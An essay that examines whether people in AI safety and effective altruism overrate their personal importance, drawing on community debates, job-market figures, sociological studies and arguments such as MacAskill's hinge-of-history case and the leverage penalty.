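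A different reply is that the villain example supports heroic responsibility, because criminals have to show initiative when nobody else will commit their crimes for them, while someone with a decent aim can expect others to take care of it. If so, people with bad aims already take all the responsibility they need, and encouraging more of it would mostly help people with good aims. In the earlier discussion, another defender made a similar point by comparing heroic responsibility to rationality, which bad people can also use but nobody thinks good people should give up. Wei Dai answered that he wants the rest of the community to keep the norms that restrain bad people, and that he had never hoped to persuade bad people themselves.

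### Duty and the feeling of control

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, she admits that she often feels as if saving the world were her job, and therefore something she could do if she only tried harder. She gets angry with herself for not persuading more people. She calls this sense of responsibility "a delusion of omnipotence" that passes for compassion and duty.

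Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", and normally use the principle to excuse people. If you couldn't have saved the drowning man, you had no duty to. Elmore describes people who apply it in reverse: they are certain they have the duty, so they conclude that they must have the power. Every day without victory then looks like a personal failure. She thinks the belief is so seductive because it implies that victory is achievable. To give it up, she has to accept that everyone she is trying to protect could die even if she does her best. That is excruciating for a few minutes, and afterwards she can carry on calmly. She can see through the belief whenever she stops to think, so it isn't a delusion in the psychiatric sense. She sees the same mistake in those who hope to build a superintelligence and command it, and considers it a large part of the danger.

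In a campaign, the feeling of control may also affect which projects people choose. Protests start small and need a lot of cooperation. New volunteers who feel that everything is urgent often prefer to dream of making a viral post or video, which they could do alone in a few days but which will almost certainly change nothing. Some accuse patient organisers of not taking the danger seriously. This account of volunteers comes from people who organise protests and want more help with them, so it may slightly underrate the value of videos.

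The volunteers reasonably ask whether somebody should work on plans that produce results within three years, since dangerous AI might arrive by then. The organisers answer that many people who invoke the short deadline aren't carrying out any such plan. They say these people are panicking and have ruled out all the slower projects that might have helped. If nothing useful can be done in three years, it makes sense to work on projects that would help if there is more time.

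Defenders of heroic responsibility can agree with nearly all of this. Some of them consider overresponsibility a form of irresponsibility, like negligence, because a person who cared about the outcome would drop any attitude that made her worse at securing it. But then accepting heroic responsibility no longer means adopting any particular state of mind. It might mean that Elmore should stop thinking of the outcome as hers, if she campaigns better that way.

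The belief can also be enjoyable. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews guests for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in EA, recalled feeling a kind of high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, and she had a chance to work on it. The ideas were also interesting, a bit like good science fiction. She found this awkward to admit, but therapists who treat people in the field told her it was common.

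Her guest, Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, called it "an incredibly attractive idea" to have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world. He thinks special knowledge also attracts people in many areas besides existential risk, and that it can give them a sense of meaning and a community that shares the knowledge.

The belief can be attractive and still be true. A doctor who is the first to notice an epidemic might feel the same thrill and be right. But the attraction gives people a reason to check the flattering parts of the belief, those about scarcity and about themselves, more carefully than the rest. AI safety now has almost three times as many people working in it as in 2022. Someone who joined that year and mainly wants humanity to survive has reason to welcome the growth, but she may be slow to notice it if part of the appeal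 was being one of the few who knew.

### Predictions and moral objections

Most of the items on Shah's list are predictions that a researcher could test. She could ask several hundred people in AI safety whether they think the outcome depends on them personally, then track who leaves jobs that their colleagues consider useful over the next few years. Shah should expect more departures among people who believe this, while Jeyapragasan should expect no difference. But a difference wouldn't prove that the belief caused the departures, because restless people may be more likely to adopt it.

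Long shots can be tested too, if founders say in advance what would count as success and how likely it is. If 300 independent projects each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail is only about 5%. So 300 failures would be strong evidence that the founders had been too hopeful. Nobody can measure whether a project prevented human extinction, so the founders would have to choose a smaller goal, such as getting a law passed or a method adopted by AI companies.

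A survey could also check some implications of Greenberg's remark and of the complaint about volunteers and viral videos. Wei Dai's claim about the race is also factual, but it is much harder to test, because nobody can rerun the last fifteen years without the idea. Leaders' talk of saving the world doesn't settle the question, since they might say the same things if they only wanted money.

The objection about consent doesn't depend on any of these predictions. Even if the race ends well and superintelligence cures every disease, the companies will have gambled with everyone's lives without asking, and someone who thinks this was wrong needn't change her mind because of the outcome. Whether a person who did her best is still at fault is also a moral question, and so is how to weigh failures to act against mistakes in acting. Even if Shah turned out to be right about every item on his list,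 people could still disagree about how many botched projects to accept in exchange for a few that worked. Someone who thinks letting a person die is as bad as killing them might accept far more than someone who thinks killing is much worse.

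## The case that the community and its job market are the cause

Shah and Elmore both start from something people believe and work out how it affects them. Other observers think the belief needs explaining. In their view, an intelligent 24-year-old who has never held a full-time job comes to think that the future may depend on her because she has joined a community that recruits, ranks and employs people in ways that would give most newcomers the same idea.

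People who hold this view disagree about what is to blame. Some think the community teaches its members to feel special, and that this feeling causes the trouble. Others think the feeling causes very little. They argue that people are anxious because they have six-month contracts and more successful friends, and that they describe this as worry about humanity because it sounds more dignified. The first explanation implies that EA groups should change what they tell newcomers, whereas the second implies that groups can keep their message and funders should pay for longer contracts.

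### Recruitment

Much of the money went first to institutions that already select for talent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, through nonprofits and grants, to persuade elite institutions that AI might threaten humanity's survival. This spending produced a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

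Students meet the movement early. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* quoted an undergraduate who called EA "a huge trend on campus, seeping into everything". 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, whose president is due to graduate in 2029. Students eat pizza and talk about their career plans, as they might at any student club, but the magazine describes student EAs as determined to rescue humanity from AI. These students have also spent years passing exams that most people fail, so they won't find it odd to be told that they are unusually well placed to help.

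Recruiters have their own reason to feel important. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post about building the field, describes "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which someone who brings in two people like herself has doubled her impact. The post objects that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do the research.

The argument also leads people to count the same work several times. Suppose one person recruits two others, each of them recruits two more, and each of those does the same. That makes 15 people, each doing one unit of useful work. If everyone counts her own work plus that of everybody who joined because of her, the founder counts 15 units, her two recruits count seven each, the next four count three each, and the last eight count one each, for a total of 49. The group can honestly come to believe that it has done 49 units of work instead of 15, because each person is right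 that the work she counts would not have happened without her.

The most detailed study of how EA addresses newcomers is Gleiberman (2023), *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. Gleiberman spent four years reading EA's websites and forums without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, recovered deleted web pages, and followed the movement's funding. Gleiberman concludes that EA has had two messages from the start. The public one is about giving to the global poor. The other, which leaders and committed members discuss among themselves, is about AI and existential risk. Phrases such as "doing good" fit both, so the poverty work attracts recruits and lends credibility, and some recruits later move on to AI. As early as 2012, MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers often made this move.

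Someone who makes the journey may well feel special by the end, because at each stage she learns that most people have misunderstood the movement, until she is one of the few who understand it. This is an inference from Gleiberman's findings, and the study didn't test it. Gleiberman chose not to interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism advises them on how to talk to outsiders, and their forum posts seemed likely to be more candid. The posts may be more candid about the leaders' strategy, but they are a poor guide to how an ordinary recruit felt. The sample also favours posts by leaders and posts about outreach, where talk of strategy is most common.

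A more innocent explanation also fits the same texts. "Do the most good you can" is such a broad aim that people with different assumptions will choose different causes. Someone who doubts that anyone can influence the far future will buy malaria nets, and someone who thinks we can will probably look at AI. People who moved from one to the other may have found the arguments convincing. Both explanations can be right, since the community can welcome the move even if people made it because the arguments convinced them.

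### Getting into the top one per cent

Newcomers also learn that impact is heavy-tailed. In the earlier example of a hundred projects, a single one did 91% of the good. Anyone who accepts this will want to know whether she could be the outlier. She can't tell from her daily work, because nobody can see whether a research paper has made extinction less likely, so the closest she can get to an answer is being accepted by a famous programme.

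MATS, one of the most prestigious AI safety fellowships, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted between 4% and 7%. A student who gets in can reasonably conclude that she is good at this work. But the programme's co-director has said that many of the people it rejects are proficient researchers, so if she had turned the place down, someone nearly as good would have taken it. The low acceptance rate may make her feel irreplaceable, even though it is evidence that others could do the work.

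Few people work in AI safety, yet the field turns most applicants away, because the shortage is mainly of experienced people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide updated in September 2026, starts from the fact that far more people apply for fellowships, courses and projects than organisations can take. In late 2025 MATS interviewed hiring managers and funders, who described organisations that would hire only senior staff able to work almost without supervision. Graduates hear that the field desperately needs people, but may not hear that it mainly needs experienced ones.

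Rejection is now the normal result even for a strong candidate. If she applies to six programmes that each accept 5% of applicants, and they decide independently, the chance that all six reject her is about 74%. At the old acceptance rate of 15%, it would have been 38%. The real chance is probably higher, because selectors look for similar things and tend to reject the same people.

*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* describes its author's six months of "floundering", spent thinking about which cause mattered most, reading 80,000 Hours and applying to "fellowship after fellowship without success". One reader asked whether these had mostly been the highly competitive paid fellowships. This reader expected people to take an introductory course and then apply to the competitive programmes just to check that they couldn't get in directly. That is sensible advice for someone who can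 put a rejection down to bad luck, but it is much harder on someone who thinks a rejection shows whether her life will matter.

### Status and long hours

Colleagues who can't observe each other's impact will judge each other by what they can observe, such as who works late and who sounds clever in conversation. Some people in AI safety want the community to admire overwork less. There is little evidence on how common this admiration is, beyond the impressions of people who have experienced it.

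*The Seeker's Game*, a collection of stories based on interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, includes a young AI safety researcher called Hamlet. He avoids asking stupid questions because he thinks the Berkeley community is rampantly elitist, though he also thinks that having so many driven and talented people around leads to advanced conversations and remarkable collaborations. The interviewee endorsed the story less strongly by the time it was published. If it is even half right, avoiding questions is slowing Hamlet's learning, and he would have the same problem at an elitist law firm with no mission to save people.

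Someone from another industry where mistakes can be catastrophic described a different arrangement. When several companies faced similar safety problems, the people responsible at each one met regularly to work through them. These were technical meetings, not support groups, but this person later realised that they had stopped feeling alone with the problem, even though the danger was no smaller. This is only one recollection, but it is what we should expect if the way people organise their work affects how heavy the responsibility feels.

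### Friends, employers and funders in one circle

Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, as the default conference centre and clubhouse of the rationalist community. Many people who worry about AI share group houses in the Bay Area, and a few raise and homeschool their children together. Funding also comes from a small circle. In 2024, MATS fellows who wanted to stay for an extension needed an outside grant, and they typically got it from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, or from Open Philanthropy.

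A safety researcher who concludes that her line of research is useless may have to explain this to her housemates, her boss and the person who approved her grant, who may all belong to the same social circle. She may be putting her home and friendships at risk, which an accountant who stops believing in the importance of tax compliance is not. This gives her good reasons to avoid the conclusion or keep quiet about it, and either way her colleagues see one more person who appears to have no doubts.

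This would explain why people don't leave, but so would job satisfaction. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety, which fits either explanation. Surveying people who left about what they lost by leaving would be more informative.

A close community can be hard to leave, but it can also make worry about AI easier to live with, which outsiders tend to miss. One person who returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia after taking part in an AI safety programme found thinking about AI there close to maddening, because hardly anyone around them understood. They thought people in the Bay Area had enough like-minded company to start a sports league.

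### Who gets to correct whom

For years, much of the discussion about AI safety was among researchers, company executives and the policymakers they knew. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field built on the idea that a small group of very smart people could save the world with "no help, input, or permission required". People in the field had a serious reason to be discreet, because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) did help to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

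Sociologists have focused more on how the community decides what it knows. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the community both grows and produces knowledge through the four activities they examined: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses her career based on what she reads there, and then reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. The same people teach her what the problem is, advise her on her career and judge her work.

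A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), draws on this study to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Neither would be unusual. Surgeons also train, advise and judge each other, although hospitals can track patient deaths as a measure of their work. Ahmed and colleagues described one community closely instead of comparing it with others, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, the rival community of AI ethics.

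*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) shows how the community came to see its own members as the experts. It draws on 46 interviews that Taillandier conducted between 2016 and 2021 with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism (a movement that wants to transform the human condition through technology), and on 15 further interviews about AI safety. It also follows the reasoning of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. In 2011 Karnofsky wouldn't recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, partly because few of the people best placed to judge its work endorsed it. By 2016 he had decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom or the institute's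 staff.

Karnofsky may have been right at the time, but a community that sees no experts outside its own ranks has little reason to listen when outsiders disagree. One interviewee said that the leading advocates of EA's causes had no professional background in them, and that "everybody is self-taught". Taillandier and colleagues conclude that EA shares with technology entrepreneurs the idea that gifted individuals are best placed to lead social change. This is perceived specialness applied to the group rather than to any one member.

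People in the same interviews questioned their own estimates, which suggests they weren't blind believers. One called the enormous numbers behind longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions) "kind of like magic numbers". A researcher at Bostrom's institute hoped that they were following the evidence and that it wasn't all the fad of a strange cult. Most of these interviews are also at least five years old. Some of the scientists behind AI's biggest breakthroughs, including Geoffrey Hinton, now warn about the danger, so a newcomer today can find concerned experts who never belonged to EA.

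Members complain about insularity as well. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts, all of whom already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Their biggest complaints about the community were that its arguments are too theoretical and that it is too insular. A handful also thought that people in AI safety spend too much time on theories about how their work will have an impact. But Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he sees a huge gap between what insiders and the public know, and he worries that a badly run popular movement would waste the field's reputation for expertise.

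### The comparison with religion

Critics often call EA a religion, and some members see a resemblance too. One member pointed out that the usual story about AI is very old: a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and if we do the right things before it arrives we will live in something like heaven, but otherwise we will perish. He said claims like this have rarely been correct, so someone new to the subject should start out sceptical. He accepted that a person who knows the technical arguments could still reasonably end up worried.

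In reply, another member offered different hypothetical precedents, such as a physicist in 1942 warning that atomic weapons are coming, or a doctor in January 2020 wanting to lock down a whole province. A third example was an Aztec ruler in 1519 who hears that pale strangers have landed in giant boats. His priests have often said that the sun might not rise tomorrow, so he would have had good reason to ignore the news, and he would have lost his empire. A third participant thought the Aztec example fitted surprisingly well, but only the half of the story about perishing, and found it much harder to think of a case in which people did the right things and got heaven.

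These precedents all concern the stakes claim, and they settle little because the answer depends on which ones you pick. Another reply, more relevant to saviours, is that AI may be a real danger that people from Christian cultures have fitted into a familiar story, with a single powerful being and a decisive moment. Some researchers expect a more gradual change, spread across the economy and many AI systems, and this possibility may get too little attention because it makes a worse story. It also has no obvious role for a saviour, since someone who expected the danger to come from thousands of ordinary decisions by companies and governments would find it harder to believe that everything depended on her.

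A member who works on AI safety conceded that EAs resemble religious fundamentalists in acting on persuasive arguments, which most people have learned to shrug off after hearing so many that turned out to be wrong. The member believed that unusually many senior EAs used to be fundamentalists or held other strange ideas, and defended taking strange ideas seriously, arguing that EAs check them better by practising forecasting, thinking for longer and inviting criticism. This defence is fair, but it depends on criticism reaching the community, and the member was very worried that the checking might deteriorate.

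No ethnographer has yet published a study that follows a group of newcomers from their first meeting onwards. The UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute's *Putting Rational Compassion* describes a planned doctoral study that might come closer, drawing on the anthropology of conversion. Even if people joined EA exactly as they join a church, that wouldn't tell us whether AI is dangerous, since people can pass on true warnings in the same way.

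### Ordinary career pressure

A more ordinary explanation is that AI safety has a bad job market for beginners. People who run its training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, plus about 300 in other kinds of work. Between 2022 and 2025, the field grew by only about 230 posts a year. At that rate, there would be roughly ten fellowship places for every new post. The comparison is crude, because many fellowships last only a few weeks, some fellows are students who return to their degrees, and people also leave jobs that others can fill. But even if 15% of the field's roughly 1,100 staff left every year, that would add only about 165 openings.

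Some fellows respond by taking another fellowship. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that could lead directly into a job. Of these, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship, and 11.1% had gone on to another afterwards. Fellows seem to move from less prestigious fellowships to more prestigious ones. At MATS, 15.1% had come from an earlier fellowship and 6.9% went on to another. At ERA, a less prestigious step for many, 9.5% had come from an earlier fellowship and 20.2% went on to another.

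Clay thought the repeat rate was inefficient, but it also means that nearly four in five fellows had done only one fellowship. The true repeat rate will be somewhat higher, because the profiles include current fellows who haven't had time to start another. The data also leave out the people who never got a place, who had the worst time in this job market.

A fellowship often leads to more temporary work. About three-quarters of MATS fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months. MATS followed up 18 people from one cohort five months after their extension. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Eighteen people are too few to say much about the field, but MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of jobs relative to the number of researchers.

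In an online discussion of mental health in the field, one participant compared working in AI safety to being a young academic, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain prospects. Rates of distress look broadly similar in both groups. The participant accepted that the burden of existential risk must explain part of the distress in AI safety, but called this explanation flattering, which is a reason to suspect that people overuse it. It is more comfortable for someone whose funding is ending to say that she lies awake over the fate of humanity than over her job, and she may sincerely believe it.

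Another participant objected that academia is notorious for poor pay and a glut of PhDs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy, this participant argued, something about the work itself must be hurting them. The first participant replied, with figures like those above, that AI safety has a glut of candidates too, and that its beginners move between programmes lasting a few months, while a postdoctoral researcher usually has a position for a year or more.

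The reply is convincing for people at the start of their careers. It is much less convincing for people with permanent posts, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many there are. Job insecurity also can't easily explain why Elmore, who runs an organisation, still felt that saving the world was her job. Comparing how people with permanent posts and people on short grants feel, at a similar age and with similar beliefs about AI, would tell us more than any comparison with academia.

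The belief is also hard to separate from the job market, because it is one reason the market is so crowded. When people are told that the stakes are enormous and too few are helping, they change careers and put up with a lot. A graduate who thinks humanity needs her will apply a seventh time and accept a three-month contract, whereas one who only wanted an interesting job might go to a bank after her third rejection. Her persistence makes the market harder for everyone else, and she may take her exhaustion as proof of how much the work matters.

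### The view from the AI companies

AI companies pay their researchers extremely well, so these researchers offer a rough idea of which problems remain when money is not one of them. Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, interviewed Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who writes about the people who build AI. Sun had spoken off the record with friends, acquaintances and strangers who worked as researchers at the leading companies, for about an hour each, and asked how they expected AI to change the world. They were probably franker than they would have been in public, but nobody can check the quotations, and many of the researchers don't belong to the AI safety community.

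Sun asked them what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, and almost all had no idea. They expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years, and estimates of about a 10% chance that it would kill everyone weren't uncommon. When she asked why they were building it anyway, many talked about the end of disease and a life of leisure. Others thought somebody would build it regardless, so they might as well be there to make it safer.

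This last answer contains a modest version of the personal claim. The researcher thinks she can't stop the technology, but that it will go a little better if she is involved. She can believe this without thinking of herself as a saviour. Her job also pays well, which gives her another reason to believe it, and Sun found that people wanted a financial stake in AI before it made their labour worthless. They joked about ending up in a "permanent underclass". Few meant this literally, but Sun heard it often enough in private conversations to think it affected where people chose to work. A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, said about half her cohort had decided to graduate early to join AI companies.

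So a high salary doesn't seem to end people's anxiety about having a place in the future, although it may change what they are anxious about. The jokes aren't about rescuing anyone, which supports the view that much of the worry around AI is about careers. Sun's evidence fits less well with the idea that people adopt the fear of catastrophe for status. She told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" is the lowest-status label a person can have in start-ups and venture capital. Technical safety researchers are well respected inside the AI companies, but journalists and policy researchers who worry about existential risk are often ridiculed by their own colleagues. People who want to be admired for protecting humanity can expect that admiration only in some groups, which may be one more reason to stay in the community.

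Sun thinks the importance of these researchers is partly real, however. She argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs and quirks can decide what gets built and who can buy it. Her examples include Amodei's refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a single investor who backed DeepMind early on, when other venture capitalists thought the idea was crazy.

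## Could a few people really be so important?

If Sun is right that a few researchers' quirks can decide what AI companies build, those researchers are correct to think they are important, and a therapist would be wrong to treat that belief as a symptom of a saviour complex. So it matters how often the belief is accurate, and the answer differs for the stakes claim, the scarcity claim and the personal claim.

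### The hinge of history

One of EA's founders has made a well-known argument against the strongest version of the stakes claim. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that humanity was entering its most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill wants the world to do much more about extinction risk, but he thinks a strong form of Parfit's claim is very unlikely to be true.

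He measures people's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending a fixed amount of money or effort now, as opposed to investing it for later. The claim he rejects is that we are among the very most influential people (the top million, for example) out of an astronomical number who will ever live. His main argument goes like this:

1. Before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. By the same rule, a random Scot's chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.
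2. If humanity survives, it could settle other stars, and a trillion trillion people may be still to come. Your chance of being in the top million is then one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people, it is one in 100 million, about the odds of winning a lottery.
3. Only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome odds like these.
4. We have no such evidence, so it is more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong.

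The third step can be expressed as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. MacAskill points out that the case for AI deciding the whole future rests on informal arguments about things that haven't happened yet. He also wrote that few outside critics had examined these arguments in depth, which was truer in 2020 than it is now.

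The last step depends on the difference between improbable and fishy events. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10^68, so dealing a jumbled order is improbable but not fishy. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that finding yourself at the centre of history is fishy in the same way, because there is a ready alternative explanation. People find their own time more vivid than any other, and they collect arguments for things they already want done. His example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin in ancient China to crush his rivals because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler did go on to unify China, so the moment was important, but several later moments have at least as good a claim to that description.

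MacAskill also argues from history. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and did not know that humanity might last for millions of years. We would rather she had left her money to us than spent it on improving the distant future. Our descendants will probably know far more than we do, so they may wish we had left our money to them. Money invested at 5% above inflation for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, which is another reason for altruists to wait.

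MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in some ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. After 10,000 years of even 2% annual growth, there would be 10^19 times today's economic output for every atom in the galaxy. Such fast progress makes it more likely that somebody will soon invent whichever technology decides the future. In an earlier version of the argument, his post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he put the chance that we are at between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the figures felt made-up and unstable. Even a chance that low is much too high to ignore.

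### Why being early may matter

One reply accepts the arithmetic and asks which part of it is surprising. Suppose that a trillion trillion people will ever live, and that the million most influential are all alive today. Your chance of being one of them is the product of three smaller steps:

- You are among the first hundred billion people: one in ten trillion.
- You are one of the eight billion of those who are alive today: about one in twelve.
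- You are one of the top million among the living: one in 8,000.

Anyone can confirm the first two with a calendar. The one in 8,000 figure still needs checking, and so does whether early people really are the influential ones.

There is good reason to think a few people might be so important, because humanity can die out only once, and if it does so early, later generations never get a chance to prevent it. If each century carries a 1% risk of extinction, the chance that humanity dies out in the first century is 1%. The chance is about 0.4% for the hundredth century and about one in two million for the thousandth, because humanity would probably have died out by then.

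The philosopher Toby Ord would build this kind of advantage into the starting odds. MacAskill replies that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago, and that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" for no good reason. He would rather count our earliness as evidence. He agrees that it strongly supports influence somewhere in the next few thousand years, but doesn't think it points to our own lifetimes in particular. The difference matters to a donor who could save her money for a better century, but less to someone who thinks AI may kill everyone before the money can be used.

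If the future is vast, it is still a strange coincidence that we live so early in history. Some people conclude that the future probably isn't vast, or that we are living in a simulation of an interesting period. Either conclusion would weaken the hope of saving trillions of descendants.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill assumes humanity will survive, whereas people who call this century decisive usually do so because they think it might not. If the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, your chance of being in the top million is one in 7,700. If there is a 10% chance that they are the last, your overall chance is at least one in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. Raising that to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600. That is still a lot of evidence to expect from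 informal arguments, but far less than MacAskill's starting probability requires.

Most of that increase comes from futures in which we rank highly only because nobody comes after us. The calculation also assumes a 10% risk of extinction, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. So Mogensen has shown that MacAskill's starting odds aren't enough reason for a worried person to dismiss the danger, but he hasn't shown that the danger is real.

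Mogensen also finds a tension in the argument from history. MacAskill holds that we are more influential than the 100 billion or so people who came before us. By his own rule, the chance of being in the top million of that group is at most one in 100,000. If he can overcome those odds with a few observations about witches and moral progress, then informal arguments can be stronger evidence than he allows.

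The claim that the stakes are high doesn't depend on this being the hinge of history, since it can rest on what happens to people alive today. Someone who believes this is the hinge of history still hasn't learned anything about her own importance. The top million is about 900 times the number of people in AI safety.

### How scarce are the people now?

The scarcity claim was easiest to defend when hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists had heard of the problem. By late 2026, governments, the United Nations and the largest technology companies were taking some action on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on models that exceed human capabilities, and OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki,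 warned that the world was unprepared.

The petition happened to have about as many signatures as the AI safety field had full-time posts in 2025. This shows that the worry has spread well beyond the people who work on safety. It doesn't mean that the workforce doubled, because signing a petition takes a minute and some of the signatories probably already worked in the field.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly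 backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe.

Within about a day, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. Fewer people than that will have seen it, and many of them will have scrolled past. Still, someone who felt special in 2015 because she had heard of this danger can't feel special for that reason now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many similar ones hadn't. Coxon could hardly have known beforehand that his would.

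So it is no longer true that few people know about the danger, though few still work full-time on preventing it, at least compared with the number who build AI. A newer claim is that few people can do anything about the danger, and that most of them work for a handful of companies.

Coxon seems to think a few people could be that important. Fortune (2026) noted that he appealed mainly to other researchers at AI companies. He asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. Other people responded to his post by telling the public to ring their legislators, which suggests they think influence lies with the public and legislators.

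Even if influence has concentrated in these companies, it doesn't follow that each employee has much of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the risk, but nobody believes they can stop alone, because the lead would pass to whoever worries least. Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, gives much the same reason for why developers carry on, and also cites commercial incentives.

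Suppose 2,000 researchers could force their company to slow down only if at least 1,000 of them refused to work. One researcher's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 999 others refuse. She has a good reason to organise her colleagues or sign a petition, but very little reason to think that it all depends on her. She would be just as wrong to think that nothing she does can matter, which is roughly what "it's happening anyway" means.

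The exceptions are people whose positions let them decide something alone. A chief executive can refuse a customer, and the official who signs off on safety tests may be able to delay a release. There are probably some dozens of people like this, and most of them don't need a theory to explain why they are important, because it is clear from their job description.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a rule for how sceptical to be about anyone's claim to such a position. Before any evidence, the chance that you can decide the fate of *N* people is about one in *N* (*Pascal's mugging*, an EA Forum reference page on a puzzle about tiny probabilities). This is because for every person who can decide the fate of a million others, there are a million people who are not in that position.

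The rule is known as the leverage penalty, and it answers a problem that Yudkowsky raised in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is surely lying, but suppose you give him a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, and he says that 10^30 lives are at stake. Multiplying the two gives a quadrillion lives in expectation, so it seems you should pay, and if you hesitate he can name a bigger number.

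Under the leverage penalty, the chance that 10^30 lives depend on you is about one in 10^30, so the expected loss is about one life. If the stranger raises the number to 10^40, the chance falls to one in 10^40 and the expected loss stays the same. He gains nothing by exaggerating and would have to produce evidence.

When applied to AI, the penalty implies a chance of about one in eight billion that the fate of everyone alive depends on you. You would need evidence with a Bayes factor of eight billion to raise that to an even chance.

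Yudkowsky worried that a person who followed this rule could never believe the truth, however obvious it became. In his story, the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). When you refuse, he tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. You still refuse, because the chance that your brain is inventing the scene is far greater than one in a googolplex, so nothing you see could be strong enough evidence. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this "Pascal's Muggle", after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. This person would also have to reject a simple new theory of physics that fitted every observation, if it implied that humanity could one day have a googolplex of descendants.

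The trouble mostly disappears at the scale of our universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion humans of our era could decide the fate of 10^80 future lives. The leverage penalty then makes the odds about 10^68 to one against being one of those humans. Those are also the odds against getting one particular sequence of heads and tails from 226 coin tosses, yet you can learn which sequence came up by watching the tosses. Similarly, looking round an ordinary room on Earth gives you more than enough evidence that you are an early human. Yudkowsky eventually accepted a version of the penalty as the best idea available, while admitting that somebody might soon find a flaw in it.

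Petrov's case shows how evidence can overcome the penalty. The world had about 4.7 billion people in 1983, so a random person had a one in 4.7 billion chance of being the officer who received that alarm. But Petrov could see that he was sitting at a console that reported incoming missiles. Hardly anyone else on Earth was, so what he saw was very strong evidence that he had a say in what happened next.

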